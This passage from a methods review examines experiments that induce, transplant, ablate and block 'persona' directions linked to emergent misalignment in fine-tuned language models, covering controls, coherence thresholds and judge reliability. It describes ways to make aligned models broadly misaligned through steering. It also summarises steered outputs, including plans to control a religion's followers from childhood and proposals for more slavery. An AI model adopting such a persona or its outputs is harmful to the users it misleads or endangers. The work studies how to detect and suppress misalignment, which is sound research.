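With one control direction, p cannot fall below 0.5, however large the gap between the control and the tested direction. The lowest possible p is 0.05 with 19 draws of control directions and 0.01 with 99. Testing against three kinds of control requires more draws, because the standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws of each kind, but moved to 320 after finding that the corrected value could not go below 3/101, or about 0.03.

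Repeating the training run with new random seeds doesn't solve this problem. A control's measured effect depends partly on the luck of the training run and partly on the luck of the direction. If these vary independently, with standard deviations σ_run and σ_dir, the variance of the average over S runs and J directions is roughly

σ_run²/S + σ_dir²/J

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points both between runs that use the same direction and between random directions. Nine runs that all use the same random direction give a standard error of √(1 + 9), or 3.2 points, and adding more runs with that direction shrinks only the first term. If each of the nine runs uses a new direction, the standard error is √(1 + 1), or 1.4 points.

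Nadaf used a single random subspace for both the adding and the removing experiments, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between subspaces. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, drew a new random direction for each of three training seeds when they steered a model during fine-tuning. Their results therefore reflect variation in both the random direction and the training seed, though three draws give only a rough idea of the spread.

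### How the coherence threshold changes the result

Leaving incoherent answers out of the misalignment rate matters most when an intervention produces many of them. Take an invented case in which a model gives 100 responses after strong steering or ablation. Only 40 are coherent, and 8 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 8% of all responses or 20% of coherent ones. Whether the intervention seems to have worked depends on the choice of denominator and on where the model started:

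| Invented case | Coherent | Misaligned | Share of all responses | Share of coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 8 | 8% | 8% |
| The same model after steering | 40 | 8 | 8% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| The same model after ablation | 40 | 8 | 8% | 20% |

With steering, the share of misaligned responses rises from 8% to 20% when only coherent responses are counted, even though the number of misaligned responses hasn't changed. Steering may have increased misalignment, or it may have garbled harmless responses more often than harmful ones. With ablation, the share falls from 20% to 8% when all responses are counted. Garbling 60% of responses at random would produce the same fall, so the fall alone doesn't show that ablation removed the misalignment.

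The harmful share of all responses measures how often a user would get a coherent harmful answer, while the harmful share of coherent responses measures how often a coherent answer is harmful. Reporting both, along with the number of coherent responses, lets readers see when the two shares differ. Drake and Eberstadt report both for the direction they moved from one model to another. It made 3.55% of all responses misaligned, or 4.92% of coherent ones, while every control stayed at or below 1.1% by either measure.

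The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Nadaf raised the steering dose beyond the planned range, the measured misalignment rate fell because so few responses were coherent. Of the coherent responses, 87% were misaligned. Someone who saw only the falling rate might conclude that the direction had stopped working.

Filtering can also leave too few responses to support a conclusion. One of Drake and Eberstadt's models, fine-tuned on code, answered most questions in code, which left 38 coherent prose responses. None was misaligned, but a model that gives misaligned responses 7% of the time would produce none in 38 about 6% of the time. They then had the model reason step by step before answering, which made it write more prose, and 2 of 114 responses were misaligned.

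A control direction needs the same coherence check as the candidate. If the candidate leaves 60% of responses coherent and the control leaves 98%, the two disturbances aren't comparable. The researcher can raise the control's dose until coherence matches, as Drake and Eberstadt did for one of their ablation controls.

### Checking abilities and judges

Because the coherence score doesn't measure correctness, a model could lose much of its medical knowledge and still pass by giving fluent but harmful advice. Gupta and colleagues recommend running standard tests before and after any intervention, such as MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversations. Running the same tests with the control direction shows whether the candidate direction reduces ability more than an equally strong disturbance does.

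The judge can also introduce error. Many judges give only a few distinct scores, so a large number of answers can fall exactly on the threshold. Nadaf's judge used about ten values for alignment. For one model trained on bad legal advice, Gupta and colleagues got a misalignment rate of 26.9% or 42.0% depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Probability-weighted scores, which Betley and colleagues use, gave 32.7% under either rule.

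Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people or with another model. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o on whether a response was misaligned in 97.8% of 678 cases, and with their own ratings in all 100 randomly chosen cases. Raw agreement is weaker evidence when misalignment is rare. If 3% of responses are misaligned, a judge that labels every response aligned is right 97% of the time, and a random sample of 100 contains only about three misaligned responses. The correlation of 0.976 between the two judges' alignment scores is better evidence.

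Three people rated 1,368 responses for Luo and colleagues and agreed almost perfectly with one another. The automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, scored 0.56 against their ratings, on a 0-to-1 measure that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The required minimum was 0.80, so Luo and colleagues treated the judge's 246,528 labels as exploratory.

A question can also be faulty even when judges and people agree on how to score the answers. DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, reports 97.1% agreement with human raters. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of its 150 scenarios had at least one version that omitted the fact the model was supposed to be hiding. A model could fail such a question without having the information to tell that anything was false.

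Judging errors that affect the candidate and the control equally will largely cancel when the control's result is subtracted from the candidate's. Subtraction won't remove the error if the candidate changes the style of the answers in a way that biases the judge, for example by making them sound like a film villain's. The validation sample should therefore include responses steered with the candidate and responses steered with the controls.

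### When steering follows the answer format

Some experiments avoid a judge by giving the model fixed options and measuring how steering changes their probabilities. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) show that this method can measure something other than the intended trait. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then kept each direction fixed and changed what the letters meant.

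Suppose a direction is meant to favour "expected", which was originally option C but is now option A. Steering should favour A if the direction represents the meaning, or C if it represents the letter. On average across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering followed the letter. With the original lettering, it shifted the log-probability margin between the two options by 4.63. Under the five other letterings, it shifted the margin towards the original letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

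These figures are what remains after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal norm, so the random-direction control would not have exposed the problem. A random direction does not systematically favour C, so a direction that encodes "C" will easily produce a larger effect.

Gao and colleagues traced most of the effect to a small part of each direction. They identified the few dimensions that most affect the model's choice between letters, then split each direction into the part inside those dimensions and the part outside. The inside part had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on letter choice. Directions extracted before the model had read the answer options had almost no effect on letter choice.

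This result doesn't hold for every model or dataset. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the label, unlike the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, steering followed the meaning under all five new letterings. Researchers can't assume either outcome, but they can easily test for it by relabelling the options.

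In one set of pairs that Luo and colleagues used to build directions, the answer with the desired trait always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the resulting direction might encode disagreement instead of accuracy. They tested for this with mirrored prompts, in which the user was wrong in one version and right in the other. They used two models and two scoring methods, and steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as a general habit of contradicting the user would.

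Scoring free-form answers avoids the problem with multiple-choice letters, and it can reverse the result. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for three traits in two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal direction strongly increased the preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but produced no detectable increase in refusals when the models wrote their own answers. The sycophancy direction slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic. A study that scored one trait by multiple choice and another from written answers could therefore find that a direction changes only one of them because of how they were scored.

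## Adding the direction to an aligned model

If a direction v links several traits, adding it to a model that has had no bad fine-tuning should make that model broadly misaligned. The weights don't change, so any change in the answers comes from the added vector. A positive result shows that v is enough to produce the broad shift without the fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning works by moving the model along v.

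A positive result also counts against damage, provided the answers stay coherent and a comparable control direction does much less.

### The dose curve

One dose can mislead, so researchers usually try several values of α and plot the misalignment rate against them. Let C(α) be the share of responses that are coherent at dose α, and q(α) the share of those coherent responses that are misaligned. The misaligned share of all responses is

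R(α) = C(α) × q(α)

At low doses almost all the text is coherent, so R rises with q. At high doses more of the text is incoherent, and R falls once C falls faster than q rises. This is why Nadaf's measured rate fell beyond the planned range of doses, even though q was 87%. R was 45.4% at the highest planned dose and lower at the next dose, so C at that next dose was probably no more than about 0.454/0.87, or 52%.

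If incoherent responses are capped at 10%, q is at most 1/0.9 times R, or about 11% higher, so the choice of denominator makes little difference.

Testing only low doses can also miss the effect. Nadaf's two lowest doses produced almost no misalignment.

### Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with feature 10, the "toxic persona" feature, at a range of strengths. Their grader scored each valid answer to the 44 test prompts from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and counted scores of 4 and 5 as misaligned. It labeled incoherent answers and obvious satire separately.

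Misalignment rose with steering strength. At the highest strength that kept incoherence to 10% or less, feature 10 produced more misalignment than any other feature tested. When asked to design a religion, the steered model described one built on controlling its followers from childhood. When asked which historical events it would change, it proposed more slavery and killing in colonial North America. Some sentences in these samples barely make sense, so steering can visibly degrade a model's writing even when incoherence stays within the 10% limit.

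The experiment compares feature 10 with the other candidate features. This is a tougher test than a comparison with random directions in one respect, because many of the candidates have recognisable content, but feature 10's lead over them partly results from how it was selected. The experiment shows that one feature can make an aligned GPT-4o misaligned, but not how rare such features are.

### Injecting a direction chosen in advance

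Nadaf's experiment doesn't have this selection problem, because Nadaf derived the persona subspace from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and kept it fixed. Nadaf then added a direction from this subspace to that same model at layers 18, 24 and 30 while the model answered questions. The test set had 83 groups of prompts, including the eight standard questions. The model gave 50 answers to each standard question and four to each of the others, and every group counted equally in the final rate.

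As the dose of the direction increased over five levels, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of answers were coherent at every dose. A random vector of the same norm produced no misalignment at any of these doses.

For comparison, a model fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time on the same test. At the highest planned dose, the injected model was worse than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions, by an average of 36 percentage points. The slope of the dose curve, which Nadaf had chosen in advance as the main statistic, was 2.21, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 3.98. The interval excludes zero, which supports the conclusion that misalignment rises with the dose, but its upper end is about eight times its lower end, so how steeply it rises is much less certain.

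Nadaf tried only one random vector, but a gap of 45 points is very unlikely to be due to the choice of vector. A bigger limitation is that a random vector has no particular meaning. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace by telling the model that the speaker was dangerously reckless, so injecting it may work much like a strong hidden instruction to be reckless. The result is still informative because the effect extended to questions far from the four topics used for extraction (medicine, finance, sports and code). An equally long vector from the style or subject contrasts would be a useful additional control, because it comes from the same procedure and carries content without any description of a reckless speaker.

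The persona subspace also overlaps with the model's assistant direction, so part of the injection may push the model away from its usual assistant character. Injecting only the component perpendicular to the assistant direction would separate this effect from the injection's other effects.

### Selected features against random features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a search similar to Wang and colleagues' on four open-weight models, with random features as a control. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and matching copies on good advice. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were after training on harmful advice than on good advice. They then read the descriptions of the top 200 for each subject and picked features that seemed to concern jailbreaks,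 manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes.

Vetter and colleagues then added each selected feature to the aligned model at several strengths, using the eight standard questions with 30 answers each. For each feature, they kept the highest misalignment rate among the strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The control was 50 features per model, drawn at random from the same top-200 pool. They report the averages of these rates, given below, for three of the models.

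| Model | Features selected | Features that induced misalignment | Average rate, selected | Average rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The selected features scored 3.27 points higher on average than the random ones (95% interval 1.97 to 4.70). The random features were a fairly demanding control because their activity had also risen after harmful fine-tuning. As in GPT-4o, a feature's rank by activity didn't predict how much misalignment it caused.

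The averages are low because four in five selected features had little effect. The strongest feature, which Vetter and colleagues call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62.08% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned. The highest rates in the other models were 35.00% for Gemma 2, 24.58% for Llama and 16.25% for Qwen. The average estimates what to expect from a feature chosen by its description, and the highest rate shows how far the strongest known feature can push a model. Subtracting another model's random average from Gemma 3's 62% would not give the effect of steering.

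The best rates are slightly inflated, since each is the highest of many attempts and Vetter and colleagues tried extra strengths for promising features. But with 240 answers per setting, the standard error on a rate of 62% is only about 3 points, so luck can't account for much of that rate. It is less clear what the 62% means, because the steered Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans but sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical. That looks at least partly like role-play, which the judge may score the same as sincere bad advice.

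### Moving a direction between models

The experiments described so far add a direction either to the model it came from or to that model as it was before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt instead took a direction from one Qwen2.5-32B checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and added it to another. They extracted the direction by comparing misaligned with aligned responses from models fine-tuned on insecure code. The second checkpoint had not been through that fine-tuning and shared only pre-training with the first.

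The direction can be transplanted because the two models share their pre-training. A direction is a list of 5,120 numbers, and it has the same meaning in two models only if their residual streams use the same coordinates. Models that start from the same pre-trained weights roughly keep those coordinates through later training, while models trained separately from scratch would not share them. The recipient was never trained on the insecure code, so any misalignment it shows when the direction is added can't be left over from that training.

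Across three fine-tuning seeds, adding the transplanted persona direction produced misaligned responses 2.83% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same norm. In a separate, larger run with one seed, adding the persona direction produced about 71 misaligned responses out of 2,000, compared with 18 for a random direction and 11 with nothing added. A sentiment direction of the same norm produced about 3 in 800. This control matters because a sentiment direction, unlike a random one, carries content. The misaligned responses were spread over all eight questions.

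The effect is small but well above the controls. Coherence is a bigger concern. In the larger run, 3.55% of all responses and 4.92% of coherent ones were misaligned, so only about 72% of responses were coherent. By the same calculation, at least about 80% were coherent with the random direction. The persona direction therefore probably disrupted the model more than the random one did, and a 10% limit on incoherence would have ruled out this dose. Garbled text can't account for the misaligned responses, because they passed the coherence threshold and were more common than in the controls, both among all responses and among coherent ones.

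Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth seed because its model produced one misaligned response among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to define a direction. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the 2.83% applies only to fine-tunes that had already become noticeably misaligned.

### Representing a persona and expressing it

Drake and Eberstadt found that the persona direction was readable in the base model, before any instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). A classifier using the direction there reached an AUC of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But when they steered the base model along the direction, they mostly got incoherent text. They concluded that the base model represents the persona but can't reliably act it out.

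The choice of recipient matters because, if a steered model stays harmless, the direction may be the wrong one or the model may be unable to express what it represents. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by using a recipient that can express the trait. Drake and Eberstadt moved the direction to such a model, which let them test it even though the source model couldn't express it under steering. One simple check on a recipient is to prompt it to play the character. If it can't do so coherently, its failure to do so under steering is little evidence against the direction.

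However, their results conflict on which models can express this persona. In a later experiment, they added the direction to a model that had been trained on insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, to test whether this would bring out the misbehaviour. No more than 0.25% of responses were misaligned at any dose. But an instruction-tuned model that they expected to respond also stayed harmless at the same doses, which they had calibrated on the base model. In a second run with recalibrated doses, the base model became misaligned, but both instruction-tuned recipients still did not. This pattern is the opposite of the one they gave as the reason for the transplant's design. A direction from a model trained on bad medical advice also produced some misalignment in the base model, but the rate was clearly above the controls only at the highest dose.

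The 2.83% result still holds because it comes from a comparison with controls under injection. The explanation that instruction tuning makes the persona expressible is unsettled. The dose, the source of the direction and the prompt format may matter as much as instruction tuning. The same fine-tuned model gave misaligned responses 4.8% of the time when prompted in the plain-text format used in training, and 2.1% of the time in the chat format.

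### Comparing the effects

The misalignment rates range from under 3% to over 60%, but the models, questions and judges all differ. Comparing each rate with the rate that fine-tuning produced in the same kind of model removes some of that variation.

| Experiment | After adding the direction | After harmful fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4% | 27.7% | 1.6 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | 2.8% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
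| Vetter and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, best feature | 62.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best feature | 35.0% | 27.5% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best feature | 24.6% | 27.1% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, best feature | 16.3% | 26.7% | 0.6 |

For Vetter and colleagues' models, the fine-tuning figure is the highest rate among the three subjects. Their own summary lists lower maxima for Llama (22.92%) and Qwen (24.58%). With the lower figure, Llama's rate under steering would be slightly higher than its rate after fine-tuning.

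On this measure, the transplant's effect looks much stronger. Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns Qwen2.5-32B only weakly, and the transplanted direction produced a misalignment rate not far below that of fine-tuning. Subtracting the random control's 1.1% would reduce the ratio of the transplant's rate to the fine-tuning rate to about 0.5.

The researcher chooses the dose and can push the model further along v than training did, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the direction explains all of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Of the four results, Nadaf's is the strongest evidence that a direction is enough, because Nadaf fixed the direction beforehand, the random control was flat and the answers stayed coherent. Vetter and colleagues have the broadest evidence, with four models and many control features, but their largest figures come from selecting the best results.

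### Why a possible cause may not be the actual one

Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever h·v + h·u is large, where u is a direction perpendicular to v. Fine-tuning raises h·u by 3 and leaves h·v unchanged. Adding 3v to the original model would produce the same harmful answers. This steering experiment would correctly show that adding v can cause harmful answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning caused them through v.

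Some results suggest that real models have more than one such route. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in the fine-tuned versions. Nadaf's subspace could produce more misalignment than fine-tuning did, yet removing it from a fine-tuned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. The misalignment rate was 3.4% with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and 0.3% when they trained all the weights. The persona direction was available in both cases, but only the LoRA models moved towards it.

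To connect a steering result to fine-tuning, we need to know how far fine-tuning moved the model along v. If Δ is the average change in activations, that distance is Δ·v. The informative dose is therefore α = Δ·v, which adds as much of v as fine-tuning did. Suppose fine-tuning moved the model by 2 units along v and produced 28% misalignment, but adding 2v to the original model produces 5%. Then most of the effect must depend on something else that changed, alone or in combination with v. Most studies report results at the highest dose at which the model stays coherent, which doesn't show how much of fine-tuning's effect v explains.

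A rise along v isn't enough by itself to produce misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, feature 10 was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, but the misalignment score was still zero. This fits a dose curve that starts flat. Movement along v may also be a small part of what training does. In the model that Drake and Eberstadt trained with the smallest LoRA add-on, the average shift had a cosine of 0.17 with the persona direction, so only about 3% of its squared length (0.17²) lay along that direction.

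Training tends to produce changes that reduce prediction error, so v is a more plausible explanation if moving along it helps the model fit the training data. Wang and colleagues showed that it does for bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt measured how fast the error changed as they steered the original instruction-tuned model towards the persona. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving along v is one way to reduce the error on insecure code. But the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, which doesn't cause broad misalignment, so about 70% of the effect is also present for harmless data. These slopes also show only that training could reduce error by moving the model along v, not that it did.

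### Adding the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code while steering its activations towards the persona direction. Afterwards, the model was no more broadly misaligned than one steered along a random direction. More misalignment might have been expected if fine-tuning makes a model misaligned by moving it along v. Drake and Eberstadt infer that adding a direction to a running model can be enough to produce the behaviour, but that steering along it during training is not enough to make the model learn the behaviour.

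The inference is weaker than it looks because the run used one seed and a 7B model, while the transplant used 32B models. Insecure code barely misaligns the 7B model even under LoRA, with rates of about 2% or less, so there was little sign that this model and dataset could produce the effect. Drake and Eberstadt treat the result as supporting evidence and leave a 32B version to future work.

We also have a reason to expect the installation to fail even if v is the usual route. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who developed persona vectors, add a persona vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring the trait. The added vector already provides whatever help the persona gives in fitting the data, so training builds less of the persona into the weights, and little of it remains when the vector is removed. Steering towards the persona while training on insecure code may have had the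 same effect, so we can't conclude from the failed installation that ordinary fine-tuning takes some other route.

Vetter and colleagues avoided this problem by raising features through the training data instead. For each of 23 misalignment-causing features, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents, out of a million, that activated the feature most. The intended feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. But training on the raw documents did not produce coherent misalignment, and the models often answered in the style of web pages.

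For three of the features, the researchers also turned documents into question-and-answer pairs. When they only cleaned up the human-written content, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.42% in Gemma 3 27B, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents gave a misalignment rate of 3.96% at the same learning rate, so both the subject matter and the format contributed.

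Training that makes a persona feature more active is evidently not enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The increases may have been too small, since small increases can have little effect even when larger ones have a strong effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning links a persona the model already has to its role as the assistant. Training on web pages about villains would strengthen the model's representation of villains without teaching it to answer users as one.

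## Removing the direction during or after training

Adding a direction v to an aligned model can show that v is able to produce misalignment. To test whether a fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on v, researchers have to remove v. They can remove it throughout fine-tuning to test whether the misalignment develops without it, or remove it from the finished model to test whether the misalignment persists. The results can differ, because fine-tuning might first move the model along v and then build other changes that produce the same behaviour. In that case, removing v throughout fine-tuning would prevent the misalignment, while removing v afterward would leave much of the misalignment in place.

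### Blocking the subspace throughout fine-tuning

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30, for every token at every training step. Training updates each weight using the gradient, which measures how the training error responds to that weight. The projection stops any gradient from passing back through the deleted component, so training can't use that component to adjust earlier layers.

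Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the weights learned without the subspace, not how the projection affects a running model.

| Fine-tuning run | Misaligned answers | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial advice, no projection | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Bad financial advice, without the persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Bad financial advice, without a random subspace | 27.5% | 0.894 |
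| Bad financial advice, without the part of the persona subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction | 0.0% | 0.002 |
| Harmless data, without the persona subspace | 0.0% | 1.000 |

Each of the first three rows pools 2,100 answers from three training seeds. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers in 58 of the 83 groups of test prompts, and fine-tuning without the persona subspace produced none. The persona subspace overlaps with the assistant direction, so the projection might work by disturbing the model's usual assistant character. Removing that overlap first made no difference (fourth row).

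The result also held for training on reckless sports advice, where the rate fell from 25.9% to 0.0%. The ordinary fine-tune had reached 30.0% a quarter of the way through training, while the blocked model was at 0.0% at all four checkpoints, so blocking did not just slow the change.

The random subspace is a weak control here, because the model's activations probably had a much smaller component in it than in the persona subspace. Before the run, Nadaf checked that the median component along at least one direction in the persona subspace was at least 5% of a typical activation's length. For a random direction in 5,120 dimensions, the figure would be about 1%.

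### The narrow task disappeared too

Nadaf had required in advance that the model still learn the narrow task, with adherence within five percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune's. Adherence is the share of answers to questions on the training topic that match the behaviour in the training data, here bad financial advice. It fell from 0.902 to 0.000, as the model gave good advice about everything, including money.

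Nadaf points out that being a reckless financial adviser may be part of the character that the subspace represents. If so, the narrow and broad behaviours are coupled through a shared mechanism, and blocking one was bound to block the other. But the projection might instead have removed the model's capacity to represent bad characters of any kind, or kept the model from learning much from the data at all.

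The alignment scores fit this last possibility well. The average was 34 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 93 after blocked fine-tuning. The original model scored about 95 in Nadaf's injection experiment with the weakest dose of a random vector, so a fine-tune that taught the model nothing would score much the same as the blocked one. If the blocked fine-tune taught the model nothing, the 0.0% would be weak evidence about coupling, which is a claim about what happens to other traits when a model does learn the bad advice.

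Nadaf scored adherence using the same alignment score as the misalignment rate, which makes these readings harder to separate. A coherent answer to an unrelated question counts as misaligned if it scores below 30, and an answer to a financial question counts as bad advice if it scores below 50. Anything that raises every answer's score into the 90s reduces both measures to zero, so the loss of adherence is not separate evidence about the narrow skill.

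The run on harmless data is also uninformative, because adherence for a model trained on good advice means a high alignment score, and the projection could hardly have lowered adherence. The random-subspace run preserved adherence, but its alignment scores barely changed. Nadaf acknowledges that no run shows alignment rising substantially while the narrow behaviour survives.

Switching the projection off after training further complicates the interpretation. The model learned with one component of its activations missing, then answered questions with that component restored. It could have learned to give bad financial advice through the remaining dimensions, and the restored component could then have pulled its answers back towards caution. Testing the model with the projection still on would check for this. Comparing its training error with that of an ordinary fine-tune would also help,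 since the two should be similar if the model had learned the advice.

Another of Nadaf's experiments gives weak evidence that blocking structures of this kind reduces a model's ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf found an eight-dimensional subspace of weight changes shared by three published misaligned models, and kept a new fine-tune from writing into it. The misalignment rate barely fell, from 22.6% to 20.9%. But when the model was asked to depict a capable bad author, its preference for in-character text dropped from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale, compared with 9.56 when a random subspace of the same size was blocked. This subspace isn't the one in the main experiment, and Nadaf didn't measure how much the two overlap, so the result makes the worry about lost capacity more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

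### Ablating the direction in a finished model

Removing the subspace after training avoids the question of whether the model learned the task, because the model has already learned it. Nadaf took a published model fine-tuned on bad advice and projected out the same subspace, at the same three layers, while the model answered. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Projecting out a random subspace instead gave a rate of 28.2%. Nadaf estimates the relative reduction at 36.0%, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%, so the finished model relies on the subspace for roughly a third of its misaligned answers.

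Drake and Eberstadt found a larger reduction in Qwen2.5-32B after training all its weights on bad medical advice. When they ablated the model's own persona direction in the band of layers where the effect was greatest, the rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, a reduction of 54%. A random ablation matched for coherence left it near 22%. Each condition had 800 answers, so sampling error can't account for the gap, though all the answers came from one fine-tuning run. (Ablating a direction from a model trained on insecure code did not have this effect, which bears on whether directions carry over between models.)

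The larger figure doesn't necessarily mean that the 32B model depends more on a single direction. Drake and Eberstadt built their direction from misaligned answers, which risks making the test circular, and they report the result for the band of layers with the largest effect. Nadaf's 36% is the more conservative estimate, although it comes from a smaller model with a different kind of fine-tuning.

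Drake and Eberstadt also ablated the direction at every layer, which lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Their rate is a share of all responses, including incoherent ones, so the loss of coherence may account for part of the extra drop.

### Negative steering

Wang and colleagues used negative steering to weaken persona features in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Steering against each of the ten features they selected could suppress misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and this worked across models fine-tuned on different data. They selected the features by steering the original GPT-4o, so suppression in the misaligned models is a fairer test. However, their main comparison is among the ten features and doesn't include subtracting a random direction at the same strength, so it doesn't show how much of the suppression was specific to these features.

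Negative steering is also weaker evidence than ablation that a model depends on v. In the earlier example, the model gives harmful answers when h·v + h·u is large, say, above 2, and fine-tuning has raised h·u from 0 to 3 but left h·v at 0. Ablating v changes nothing because h has no component along v to remove. But subtracting 2v from h lowers the sum to 1 and stops the harmful answers, even though fine-tuning didn't change h·v. This is less of a concern for the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, since that feature became more active in the misaligned models.

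In open-weight models the results are mixed. Vetter and colleagues subtracted a feature they call "Megalomaniacal Declarations" from three misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B, trained on medical, legal and security advice. Misalignment fell from 17–28% to around 1%. The features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 7B were less reliable at reducing it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism driving the particular model's misalignment.

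They also tried strengthening features that harmful fine-tuning had made less active, such as features related to safety, and this reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting the harmful ones. Misalignment can evidently fall because something else outweighs its cause, so a successful intervention doesn't by itself identify the cause.

### Filtering the weight updates does nothing

Fine-tuning works by changing weights. If it makes a model misaligned by moving activations into the persona subspace, one might expect to prevent this by forbidding any weight update that writes into that subspace. Nadaf tested this by filtering the gradient g at every training step:

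g′ = g − UUᵀg

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona directions from all three layers (at most 12 dimensions in total), so UUᵀg is the part of g inside that span. Nadaf trained only the matrices that write each layer's results to the residual stream, so the filter applied where a direct write would have to happen.

The filter had no visible effect. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an unfiltered run that trained the same matrices. Narrow adherence was also similar, at 0.819 compared with 0.801. The activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and this one trained only two, so the experiments aren't perfectly matched, but each has its own control and their results differ sharply.

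The null result makes sense because later layers transform what earlier layers write. Suppose a later layer already adds 2(h·u)v to the residual stream. If fine-tuning makes an earlier layer write one extra unit along u, then h·v rises by 2. The filter doesn't block this change, because no weight update points along v. Projecting v out of the activations would remove the extra component regardless of which weights produced it. The filter's failure is therefore evidence that training doesn't need to write into the persona subspace directly, but doesn't show that the activations there are unimportant.

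Nadaf also ran the opposite filter, which kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace. The model was then misaligned 11.5% of the time, with an adherence of 0.507, even though the updates were confined to at most 12 of 5,120 output dimensions. Nadaf had no run that kept 12 random dimensions instead, so it isn't clear whether this effect is specific to the persona dimensions or whether any 12 would produce it.

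### Editing the weights afterwards

Changing the weights after training worked no better. In one test, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the total weight change in each of three published misaligned models, but this did not selectively reduce misalignment in any of them. There was little to subtract, because the component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, about as much as a random slice of equal size.

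In another test, Nadaf edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so they no longer wrote along the persona subspace, then extracted the subspace again from the edited model. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the original one, which the edit was supposed to have cleared. Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed.

The model need not have learned the subspace again, though that word suggests it did. If nothing in the model could write along the subspace, its activations there could hardly differ between a reckless and a cautious description of the author. The simplest explanation is that the edit left some sources of the component in place, such as matrices in other layers or the initial token vectors. Nadaf gives a related reason, that the edits relied on a simple translation of the subspace from activations into weights, which missed the weight directions through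 which fine-tuning works. All three of Nadaf's edits after training used that translation, so they count as one failed approach.

Nadaf also steered the edited model along the persona direction, and its preference for misaligned text began to rise at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. This is not very surprising, because steering adds the component back and the edit had not changed how later layers respond to it. Still, the test shows that a low misalignment rate does not prove removal, since the edited model could still act on the direction when something else activated it. The test measured the probabilities of prepared answers, not how often the model wrote harmful ones.

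### An update spread over many ranks

The weight changes behind misalignment can also be far from simple. In each matrix, the change ΔW is a sum of pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

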